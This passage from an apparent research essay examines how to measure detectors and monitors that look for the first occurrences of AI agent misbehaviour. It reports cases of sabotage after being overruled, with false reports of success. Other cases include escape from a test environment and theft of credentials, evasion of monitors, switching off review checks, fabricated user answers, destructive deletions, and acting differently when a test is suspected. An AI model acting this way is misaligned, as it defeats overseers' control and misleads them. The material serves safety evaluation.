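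The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on the SHADE-Arena and BashArena benchmarks. The strongest language-model monitors that read only the agent's actions reached 0.977 and 0.976, but cost much more to run. The probes' advantage was larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, where the best probe for the largest Qwen model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor built on Kimi K3, a strong open model. This is among the more encouraging results for unfamiliar behaviour, because the probes learned from false statements and then detected sabotage.

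The scores do not directly measure first occurrences, though. Hollinsworth and colleagues call the first step towards the secret task its "onset", but they count that step and all later ones in the run as positives. A probe could therefore miss the first of ten positive steps in a run and still have 90% recall. They also set the 1% threshold using the harmless steps in the test, and they had instructed the agents to pursue the secret task.

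Broad questions led to false positives on BashArena's long runs, so Hollinsworth and colleagues asked specifically about a hidden side task, which is close to telling the judge what to look for. A false-positive rate of 1% per step is also high for a long run. If errors at different steps were independent, a harmless run of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one false alert.

A probe can also fail because the relevant behaviour is inactive. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of the false denials when the prompt described the user as a business customer, but only 2% when it described the user as on the free tier. They suggest that the model in some sense does not believe it has the goal in that role. If so, a clean probe result before release covers only the roles that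 the testers managed to activate.

A detector with a high AUC can also lose much of its recall at strict thresholds. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by agents. The probe caught 57% of the falsified runs at a false-positive rate of 2% per neutral turn, but only 19% at 1%. For most onsets, a detector would need a false-positive rate far below 1%, and the AUC gives little indication of recall at that level.

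Test design can also overstate how well a probe detects unfamiliar deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes on true and false factual statements and tested them on ten deception datasets. It chose the best all-round probe using a few samples from three of the datasets, so the other seven are a better test of unfamiliar cases. It also reports the best probe for each dataset, chosen after testing all the probes on it. Those results are a useful upper limit, but nobody could choose a probe this way for a kind of deception they had not yet seen.

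### Known patterns and anomalies

Security engineers have long distinguished signature detection, which looks for known attack patterns, from anomaly detection, which learns what is normal and flags anything unusual. Anomaly detection seems the natural choice for first occurrences because it needs no examples of misbehaviour.

In the results that Axelsson compared in 2000, some signature detectors came close to the required false-positive rate, but their recall fell sharply on attacks they had not seen before. The anomaly detectors all had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Axelsson also suspected that the signature detectors had an easy test, because the attacks changed between training and testing but the harmless traffic apparently did not.

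Language models trained as monitors have a similar weakness. After Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on their whole training set of 153,581 examples, it missed 70% of specification gaming, up from 49%. Another version, trained on examples of flattery and bias, would look successful if judged only by recall on unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. It missed few cases of nearly every kind, but it also flagged 64% to 93% of the harmless examples.

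Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, built an anomaly detector for a related problem, in which agents leave a customer-service task unfinished without any error message. The detector uses only successful runs as its reference. For each step of a new run, it measures how many standard deviations the model's activations are from the average of the successful runs, and it scores the run by its most unusual step.

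The detector's AUC was 0.787, but just counting the steps in a run gave 0.716, because failing runs tended to be longer. Adjusting for transcript length lowered the detector's AUC to 0.679. At a false-positive rate of 10%, its precision was 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to rank runs for human review.

Anomaly detection has two further problems with detecting onsets. First, most unusual runs are harmless, since a new customer, tool or type of task is also a first occurrence. Second, the record of normal behaviour goes out of date. Naagarajan and Streif found that their reference did not carry over to a different agent, so each deployment would need a new one. A team would have to rebuild it after a model update, just when it most needs to know whether the behaviour has changed, and any misbehaviour common in the new version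 could be recorded as normal.

The table compares the measured detectors at the same two base rates, using each one's recall and false-positive rate. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (Abbasi and colleagues) | 77% | 19% | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Neural network on tool calls (Abbasi and colleagues) | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 1.5% |
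| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, on AgentDojo | 88% | 3.8% | 32% | 2.3% |
| o3, no description (Srivastav and colleagues) | 48% | 3% | 25% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.4, no description (Srivastav and colleagues) | 73% | 10% | 13% | 0.7% |
| Anomaly detector (Naagarajan and Streif) | 63% | 10% | 11% | 0.6% |

When misbehaviour occurs in one case in 1,000, none of the approaches reaches 3% precision. Most of the differences between them come from their false-positive rates, so an anomaly detector is not inherently worse than a judge with the same rate. A team could reasonably run several approaches together, but it would then have to measure the false-positive rate of the combination.

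### A test protocol

A test of a detector for first occurrences could follow these steps.

1. State the base rate and the unit before testing. If nobody knows the rate, report precision at several, such as one in 100, 1,000 and 10,000 runs. The test set itself can contain as many positives as the team can find, because the formula converts the result to any base rate.

2. Collect enough harmless runs. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.008%, a detector must raise no false alarm in about 37,500 independent harmless runs. This is less work than it sounds. In ordinary traffic nearly every run is harmless, so people need to read only the runs that the detector flags.

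3. Add hard negatives and report them separately. One example is an agent that deletes files because the user told it to. Estimate how common such cases are in real use, and weight the false-positive rate accordingly.

4. Hold out whole kinds of misbehaviour. Nobody should use the held-out kind to train the detector, write its prompt or choose its settings. Repeat the test with a different kind held out each time, and report recall for each one instead of only the average. Include unfamiliar tools and, if possible, data from a second source. If the detector fails there, train a copy on part of the new data, as Abbasi and colleagues did, to find out whether the task is learnable at all.

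5. Fix the threshold beforehand, along with the prompt, the model and the rule for combining scores across steps. The right threshold depends on the costs of misses and false alarms, but the test data should play no part in choosing it. Then report the false-positive rate that the threshold actually produces, which may be far from the intended one.

6. Run simple baselines on the same data: the persistence baseline, the length of the transcript, and a word-frequency classifier. If one of them does nearly as well as the detector, the test may be measuring something other than misbehaviour.

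7. Count a first occurrence as caught only if the alert comes at the first act.

Suppose a team follows this protocol and finds four false alarms in 40,000 ordinary runs (0.01%) and 100 in 2,000 hard negatives (5%). Hard negatives make up 2% of its real traffic. The overall false-positive rate is 0.98 × 0.01% + 0.02 × 5%, or 0.11%, and nine in ten false alarms come from the hard negatives. The team also has 40 onsets of each of three held-out kinds of misbehaviour. For each kind, the last two columns give the precision if it were the only one occurring, at the stated rate.

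| Held-out kind | Onsets caught | Precision at 1 in 1,000 | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented figures | 32 of 40 (80%) | 42% | 7% |
| Unauthorised password use | 20 of 40 (50%) | 31% | 4% |
| Concealed deletion | 4 of 40 (10%) | 8% | 0.9% |

Average recall is 47%, but the 95% confidence interval for recall on concealed deletion is about 3% to 24%. If the next unfamiliar behaviour resembles concealed deletion, the detector will probably miss its first occurrence. Reducing false alarms on the hard negatives would improve precision most. Halving them would raise precision for invented figures at a rate of one in 1,000 from 42% to 57%, without changing recall.

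## Looking for a first occurrence before release

A behaviour that nobody has seen may still have a small but measurable probability on prompts that testers already have. If testers can measure that probability, they may be able to forecast a first occurrence instead of waiting for one. Otherwise, they can try to provoke the behaviour in a simulation or train a model to produce it.

### Forecasting from near misses

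If a behaviour appears in none of a thousand test responses, the test gives only an upper bound on its rate. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from the same prompts by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that it produces the behaviour when the model is sampled once. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can produce a hundred harmless responses and then a harmful one. A prompt with a p of 1% and one with a p of one in a billion usually look equally safe after a single response, but the first is ten million times more likely to produce the behaviour each time it is sampled.

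The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure p for each test prompt. The tester can sample many responses and count. If the behaviour is a fixed piece of text, the tester can instead read off the probability that the model assigns to it, which is much cheaper.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p). The score rises with p but has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores can never give a probability above 100%.
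3. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of how common such scores are. Among 1,000 prompts, about one in 1,000 reaches the highest score and about one in 100 reaches the tenth highest.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The highest values in large samples tend to follow one of three patterns. In one, the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the frequency falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow this pattern.

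Suppose the highest p is 0.1% in 100 prompts and 1% in 1,000. These two points are enough to show the calculation.

| Prompts | −ln p | Score | Highest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 3.07 | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.05 | −0.72 | 13% |

Each tenfold increase in prompts adds 0.41 to the score, which multiplies −ln p by two-thirds. Someone who assumed p would keep growing tenfold would have predicted 10% and then 100%.

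The worst prompt accounts for only part of the risk. On the same line, the 100 worst of 10,000 prompts have probabilities from 4.6% down to 0.1%. If the model answers each of them once, the chance of at least one occurrence is about 36%, and the other 9,900 prompts add to it. Jones and colleagues call the chance of at least one occurrence over all prompts the aggregate risk, which for a new deployment is the chance of an onset.

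### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse. They generated prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured the probability of a specific harmful answer from two Claude models and their base versions. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

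The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous error here, and the forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors may have mattered little in practice, but a developer could not have known in advance which forecasts would fail.

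To test for misaligned acts, they generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that give a model its role, such as medical or sales assistant. Using these prompts, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration (copying its own weights or other important information elsewhere). Here p is the probability that the model picks the misaligned answer.

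| Forecast | Average error | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p, all questions | 5 percentage points | 12 percentage points |
| Highest p, if no test prompt reached 50% | 14 percentage points | 18 percentage points |
| Share of prompts above 50%, if no test prompt reached it | 1.05 orders of magnitude | 4.10 orders of magnitude |

The last two rows matter most for first occurrences, because no system prompt in the test had yet made the misaligned answer the more likely one. The method was only slightly better than the baseline at forecasting how bad the worst prompt would be, but its forecasts of how common bad prompts would be were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with about 13,000 for the baseline.

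A model that picks a misaligned answer on a multiple-choice question may not act the same way when it has tools and a long task. The test and deployment prompts also came from the same distribution, and the deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Because researchers have to name a behaviour before they can measure its probability, the method can forecast when a known kind of misbehaviour will first appear in a new model, but not a kind that nobody has thought of.

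### Prompts missing from the test

Suppose that in the worked example, one prompt in 20,000 is of an unusual kind that produces the behaviour half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts would have a 5% chance of including one, while a deployment of 100,000 would include about five. The line would still predict a highest p of 13%.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found such errors with real prompts. They used toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models they tested. In one of the worse cases, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

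Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low. Schwarzer and Niekum explain that random noise usually pushes such forecasts up, while leaving a kind of prompt out of the test pushes them down. Prompts from a single generator are probably less varied than prompts from real users, so the earlier results may understate the danger of a forecast that is too low.

Their remedy is to fine-tune the model until its worst cases fall on the line. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a median factor of 3.3. However, the training data need to include the unusual prompts, so the remedy probably does not help with kinds of prompts that nobody has collected.

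### Measuring small probabilities

Sampling enough responses to measure a small p takes a lot of compute. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small models, without trying to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely response, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 sampled responses to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%. These measurements took more than three million responses per model.

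Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They altered a model's activations to make it less safe, sampled responses from the altered version, and weighted each response by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the altered one. If the altered version is 1,000 times as likely to produce a particular harmful response, that response counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* suggests using precise estimates of this kind as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecast.

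The method requires access to the model's internals and an altered version of the model that misbehaves in the same ways as the original would. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording of a request could change p by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk once the model is in use.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often rare behaviour occurs using only a model's responses. They sample prompts, keep those that produce the most severe responses, generate variations on them and repeat. If each round keeps a tenth of the prompts, three rounds reach events with a probability of one in 1,000. They estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long responses with as few as 200 evaluations.

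This works because length increases gradually, so each round can move closer to the target. Covert sabotage has no obvious measure that increases in the same way. The prompts are also artificial strings of words, and Eshra and colleagues warn that their probabilities are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI avoids artificial prompts by replaying conversations that users had with an earlier model. It removes the earlier model's last response, has the new model write a replacement, and searches the replacements for misbehaviour. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this method on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates.

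They compared the forecasts with a persistence baseline, which assumes that each rate stays the same as under the previous model. The replays were more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not better overall. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the replays were more accurate for eight of these. This second comparison favours the replays because it leaves out the cases where "no change" was nearly right, but developers most need to know about changes before a release.

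Williams and colleagues know of one significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during the period. In what they call calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 began to use its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. An automated audit of the replays would have found this before release. But they ran the test in retrospect, and the behaviour was fairly common, so the test provides little evidence about whether an audit would catch rarer misbehaviour when it first appears.

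They later forecast that GPT-5.4 would do the same in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the replay environment and the real one. That problem should be fixable, but for now a low forecast is not good evidence that a behaviour will be rare.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), its method of simulating deployment can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that limit could still occur nearly 5,000 times in a billion messages.

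Agents are harder to replay because their actions change files and websites. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools' results and gave it the original run, a copy of the code and records of past tool calls. A judge model then did no better than chance at telling real runs from simulated ones. When the simulating model didn't have this information, the judge picked the real run 88% of the time.

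### Searching constructed deployments

Replays cover situations that resemble past use, but researchers can also construct other situations and look for misbehaviour in them. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) imagined settings where an agent could do serious harm, wrote them as simulated deployments, and ran them with Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool. They read the transcripts and revised the scenarios by testing them on some of the models. Once they had found a convincing case, they ran that scenario 20 times on each model.

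In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro works as a research agent at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself, and the project lead has overruled the objection. In the transcript that Lynch and colleagues describe in most detail, Gemini secretly replaced a data file with zeros, so the experiment ran normally but did nothing. Gemini then reported success and admitted the change only when the project lead asked specific questions.

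Gemini covertly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and Kimi K2.6 made a covert change in one. The other ten models never acted covertly in their 200 runs, but most of them sometimes intervened without permission and told the team.

This is strong evidence that Gemini can behave this way without being told to. It also gives people building a detector realistic positives, along with hard negatives in which a model openly interferes. But the 12 covert runs come from one scenario, so recall calculations should treat them as one group.

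The rates are much less informative. Lynch and colleagues searched for failures and fitted the scenario especially to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so a different version might have provoked another model. Even for this exact scenario, 20 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%. The search also doesn't measure how often an agent in real use will object to its task, lose the argument and have the access it needs to interfere.

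### Training a model to misbehave

A developer can also create positives through training. In August 2026, Anthropic described Hacker-Opus, a model it had trained on 80 of its own training environments where cheating could earn the reward (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). Models had exploited some of these environments in real training runs, and reviewers had found that the others were exploitable.

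In simulated hacking exercises, Hacker-Opus broke out of its test environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The version it was trained from never made an unauthorised attack. In a simplified simulation of an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic found that a model trained like Hacker-Opus carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

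The comparison with the starting version is good evidence that rewarding one kind of misbehaviour can cause another, more serious kind to appear. It doesn't show how likely this is in ordinary training, where exploitable environments make up a much smaller share of the mix. Qi and colleagues found no self-preservation or sabotage of research, so Hacker-Opus provides no positive examples of those behaviours.

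Hacker-Opus is a demanding test for an audit because it appeared aligned wherever there was no clear grader to satisfy, and ordinary behavioural evaluations gave little sign of a problem. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports an easier test, with three models that had learned to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and flagged neither of two harmless models. Three successes out of three are consistent with a true recall as low as 37%.

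*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* points out that alignment researchers cannot compare their results with the dangerous models they want to understand, because those models do not exist yet. Researchers who study a disease in mice, by contrast, can compare their results with human patients. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that small changes to Anthropic's normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment, but those experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which were much less capable than the model the report assesses.

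A detector could also learn to recognise the trained model instead of its misbehaviour. To prevent this, a team can include the model's harmless runs as negatives, along with the starting version's runs on the same tasks. The team should also report recall on artificial positives separately from recall on natural ones.

### Milder precursors

A team might not need to see a severe act if a milder one reliably came first. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* relies partly on the absence of such precursors. Earlier models were probably not capable enough to hide a consistent harmful goal, so the report treats the lack of warning signs as evidence that Anthropic's training does not tend to produce such a goal.

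The argument is reasonable when each model resembles the last. Anthropic gave it less weight for Claude Mythos Preview because the jump in capability was larger than between earlier releases. The argument also does little to rule out the effects of someone corrupting the training data, which could change a model's behaviour abruptly.

Precursors that do appear are hard to use because they are common and usually lead to no known incident. After the 2026 break-ins, Anthropic searched its training records for mild forms of biased reasoning, in which a model recognises a constraint and then argues its way around it. A typical example is a model deciding that a violation is acceptable because the tests won't check for it. The search flagged about 2% to 4% of training episodes in all five models examined.

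Late in training, the rate of this precursor was 2.0% for Mythos 5, whose incident worried Anthropic most. It was 2.5% for Mythos 5.1 and 2.7% for Opus 5, both of which behaved better in later tests. Ranking the five models by this rate would have placed Mythos 5 as the safest.

Anthropic also looked for a narrower precursor, but it was little more useful: reckless or dishonest acts that a model excused on the grounds that a website was simulated, as Mythos 5 had done in its incident. On certain computer tasks, the late-training rate was 0.14% for Mythos 5 and 0.21% for Opus 5. Early in training, the rate for Mythos 5 was 0.65%, but Anthropic gives no early figures for the other models.

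Evidence is mixed on whether reward hacking leads to worse misbehaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes models that learned to exploit their rewards without becoming severely misaligned. It also summarises an earlier Anthropic experiment, using real coding environments, in which reward hacking did lead to sabotage and cooperation with malicious users.

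Suppose 15 of 20 model versions show a precursor and two of those 15 later cause a serious incident, while the other five versions cause none. The precursor has a recall of 100% but a precision of 13%, barely above the 10% base rate. It could help a team decide where to look, but it would be a poor reason to cancel a release.

Acting on a precursor also makes it harder to learn what it would have led to. Before Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training, the model had been writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Discarding the training was sensible and lost little work, but now nobody can know whether the habit would have led to anything worse. Ignoring warnings can also do harm. Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correctly flagged training environments as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use for longer.

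### Models that suspect a test

A test before release is useful only if the model behaves during the test much as it would in real use. Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise a test. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test or from real use. Monitors also searched the original model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any reasoning about oversight.

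| Setting | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Evaluations for scheming | 99.99% | 27% | 62% |
| Evaluations for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a public coding test | 100% | 0% | 29% |

The copy relied largely on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions. A model that behaved well whenever it detected such clues would pass nearly all the conventional evaluations but reveal its misbehaviour in most replays. This is a strong reason to use replays, even though they miss the rarest behaviours.

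The middle column probably understates awareness. GPT-5.2 mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of the reward-hacking runs, although its copy recognised all of them as tests. A model's behaviour may also depend less on whether it is in a test than on who is judging it. In July 2026, OpenAI defined reward-seeking as a model adapting to what it believes its grader rewards, and counted a monitor in real use as a grader. Training checkpoints of several frontier models already reason explicitly about what the grader will reward.

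A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave better. In the sabotage scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro said in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It covertly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, so the two rates did not clearly differ. No other model voiced the suspicion in more than five runs.

In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises, Claude models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they treated at least part of the situation as fake, so the rate of harm in such a test may be higher than in real use. But discarding these positives would be a mistake, because a model can wrongly believe it is in a simulation. Mythos 5 repeatedly said it was in one while attacking real systems.

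## What continuous monitors catch and how to measure what they miss

A monitor flags some of a deployed model's misbehaviour, but the rest stays in transcripts that nobody reads. To measure its monitor's recall, a team therefore has to search those transcripts for misbehaviour the monitor missed.

### From transcript to reviewer

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. A language model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads each conversation after the agent has acted, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and everything it saw. The monitor grades what it finds by severity, and people receive the more serious cases within 30 minutes. The monitor covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the remainder comes from custom or local setups.

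In tens of millions of runs, the monitor raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, but none at the highest level for a real conversation. The highest level is meant for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The monitor found agents that encoded commands to evade monitoring, called other versions of themselves to get around restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet.

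The severity grade can depend on how someone interprets strange behaviour. One agent received hundreds of identical messages asking for the time. It eventually answered with text posing as instructions, including one to delete the folder holding the user's login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at manipulation. A critic replied that the agent seemed to be trying to make the messages stop, which would make the act deliberate and perhaps warrant a higher grade.

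Anthropic filters its alerts more heavily before anyone reads them. Its *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a monitor that checked at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees and raised about 10,000 alerts a week. A second model removed common false positives, and a third step summarised what was left. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week, and found nothing that would have contributed significantly to a catastrophe.

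By April, Anthropic had extended the system, and researchers were reading about 50 transcripts a week. One monitor now read only the model's replies. Another read both prompts and replies, but only for a random sample of exchanges, at a rate that depended on the type of traffic. The table shows the chance that this sample includes at least one exchange with evidence of a given act.

| Internal traffic | Share sampled | Evidence in 1 exchange | Evidence in 10 | Evidence in 100 |
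|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequential tool calls by common coding agents | 25% | 25% | 94% | nearly 100% |
| Other programs that use tools | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| Everything else | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

The fuller monitor also checks whatever the reply-only monitor flags, so the real chances are somewhat higher. But a brief act in the second kind of traffic would probably never reach the fuller monitor, however good that monitor is. The sampling rates were the same in the summer, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's next risk report.

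Some agents ran outside the monitoring system. The commentary describes an employee whose AI use Anthropic neither logged nor monitored. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and the agent started others with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs, and people noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check. It has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

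### Rates with different denominators

In another 2026 project, researchers had language models grade 8,600 real coding sessions, some from their own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset of sessions by open-source developers. They looked for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its work without permission, and overselling, in which it makes the work sound more complete or better tested than it is. They found severe monitor evasion in 1.9% of the public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%.

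In one severe case, an agent switched off the rule that required human review, merged its code into a project's main version and switched the rule back on. In another, a tool that should have collected the user's answers returned empty results sixteen times, and the agent made up the answers and recorded them as the user's decisions.

If "tens of millions" means 20 million, OpenAI's moderate alerts came from about one run in 20,000, and severe monitor evasion in the public sessions would be 380 times as common as those alerts. The two figures measure different things, so this ratio is very weak evidence about which agents behave better.

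| Figure | What counts | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9% | Severe weakening of a check | Coding session |
| About 1,000 in tens of millions | Moderate alert, including staff tests | Conversation, compared with runs |
| About 1% (Anthropic, April) | Any flag by the fuller monitor, before filtering | Monitored internal traffic |
| Under 0.0002% (Anthropic, April) | Dishonesty about a reckless act, or an attempt to make it harder to notice | Model reply |

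The definitions of severity differ most. The session researchers called a case severe if it was blatant or had serious consequences, so a blatant lie about test results could qualify even if it did no damage. OpenAI may well have graded the same lie lower.

Changing the unit can change a rate by a large factor even if the behaviour is the same. *SWE-chat* describes a dataset of 6,000 sessions with 355,000 tool calls, or about 59 calls per session. If each session with severe evasion contained one bad call, a rate of 1.9% per session would be 0.03% per call.

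Many sessions also had no check to evade, so the rate would be higher among sessions that had one. But a single user accounted for almost half the severe evasion cases, possibly because their instructions included explicit rules for code review. Misbehaviour by coding agents also tends to persist across neighbouring sessions on the same project. The 1.9% figure is therefore less certain than it would be if it came from thousands of independent sessions.

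All these figures count detections, and the detectors' recall is uncertain. To avoid false positives, the session researchers used a second model to generate arguments against every severe finding, and the graders treated unclear cases as not severe. The researchers also found lies by omission hard to detect, because a judge has to check the whole transcript for something missing. In its own work on cheating, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, sensibly checked its monitor against cases that people had found by hand and reported its counts as lower bounds.

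To compare two agents properly, a team would have to run both on the same tasks and grade them with the same monitor and definitions.

### When there are no alerts

We can use OpenAI's result at the highest severity level to bound how much scheming took place only if we know the monitor's recall on scheming. If the monitor catches each act independently with probability r, the chance that it misses all of N acts is (1 − r)ᴺ. The table gives the largest N for which this chance is at least 5%.

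| Recall on the most severe acts | Acts that could have occurred without an alert |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |

This calculation does not use the number of runs. Dividing its result by the number of runs gives roughly the rule-of-three bound, adjusted for recall, which can sound more reassuring than it should. Twenty-eight acts in 20 million runs is a rate of about one in 700,000, but it would still mean 28 acts of scheming inside an AI company.

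Recall on real scheming is unknown because nobody has confirmed cases to test on. METR's *MALT* (2025), a set of 10,919 labelled agent transcripts, is meant to help with the broader lack of public data on misbehaviour in realistic tasks. Anthropic has tested its monitors mainly on constructed cases, and the results varied widely between cases. The February and April rows below concern different monitors.

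| Test cases | Caught |
|---|---|
| Synthetic runs with subtle attacks (February) | 91% of 187 |
| Simple red-team runs from UK AISI (February) | 37 of 37 |
| Synthetic runs with dangerous or scheming behaviour (April) | 100% |
| Internal transcripts with reckless or insecure acts (April) | 5 of 7 |
| Best attack strategy found by a human tester (April) | about 0% |

The fourth row is probably the closest to real use, but seven cases are too few to tell whether recall is nearer 30% or 95%. An earlier version of the monitor caught six of the seven, although it did worse on most of the other tests.

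The last row comes from a METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system. If the monitor almost never catches acts that use this strategy, a lack of alerts can't be used to set a useful upper limit on how many occurred. Anthropic thinks its model would be unlikely to find such weaknesses by itself, and withheld the details so that future models could not learn them from training data. The monitor stopped 14 of 15 groups of model-written attacks, with the groups differing in how much the models knew about the best strategy. This is decent evidence about models of early 2026, but a more capable model might find the strategy unaided.

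The monitor also misses more misbehaviour in long transcripts. On a set of 20 difficult cases, recall fell from 87% to 63% when Anthropic put 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless text before the misbehaviour, and to 32% when it added another 200,000 after the misbehaviour. The second drop is less relevant in practice, because Anthropic runs the monitor many times during a long transcript.

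A monitor may produce no alerts because it is switched off. For eleven months until April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological misuse were off for the contractors who supply human feedback. The same setting turned off the logging of flags, so the lack of flags across about 133 million exchanges was not evidence that no misuse had occurred. A later search of the stored transcripts found no sign of concerning misuse.

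### What employees notice

OpenAI also says that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others. This is worth checking, since a monitor that missed what people had already noticed would be seriously flawed. But it is a weak test of recall because employees mostly notice conspicuous acts, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch.

Suppose agents commit 100 acts of misbehaviour, 20 obvious and 80 subtle. Employees report ten of the obvious ones. The monitor catches all 20 obvious acts but only eight of the subtle ones, so its recall is 100% on the acts employees reported but 28% overall.

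One critic of OpenAI's announcement objected that employee reports do not show how the monitor would handle an attack designed to evade it. A member of OpenAI's monitoring team replied that the model would have to devise the attack itself, and that the monitor should be able to detect this planning in the model's written reasoning. That is reasonable for a model that writes out its plans, but a model's stated reasoning can also mislead a monitor. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might degrade. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), also from the institute, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

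### Planting known cases

The most direct way to measure recall is to plant transcripts of known misbehaviour in live traffic and count how many reach a human reviewer. This tests the whole system, including the filters and summaries that come after the first alert.

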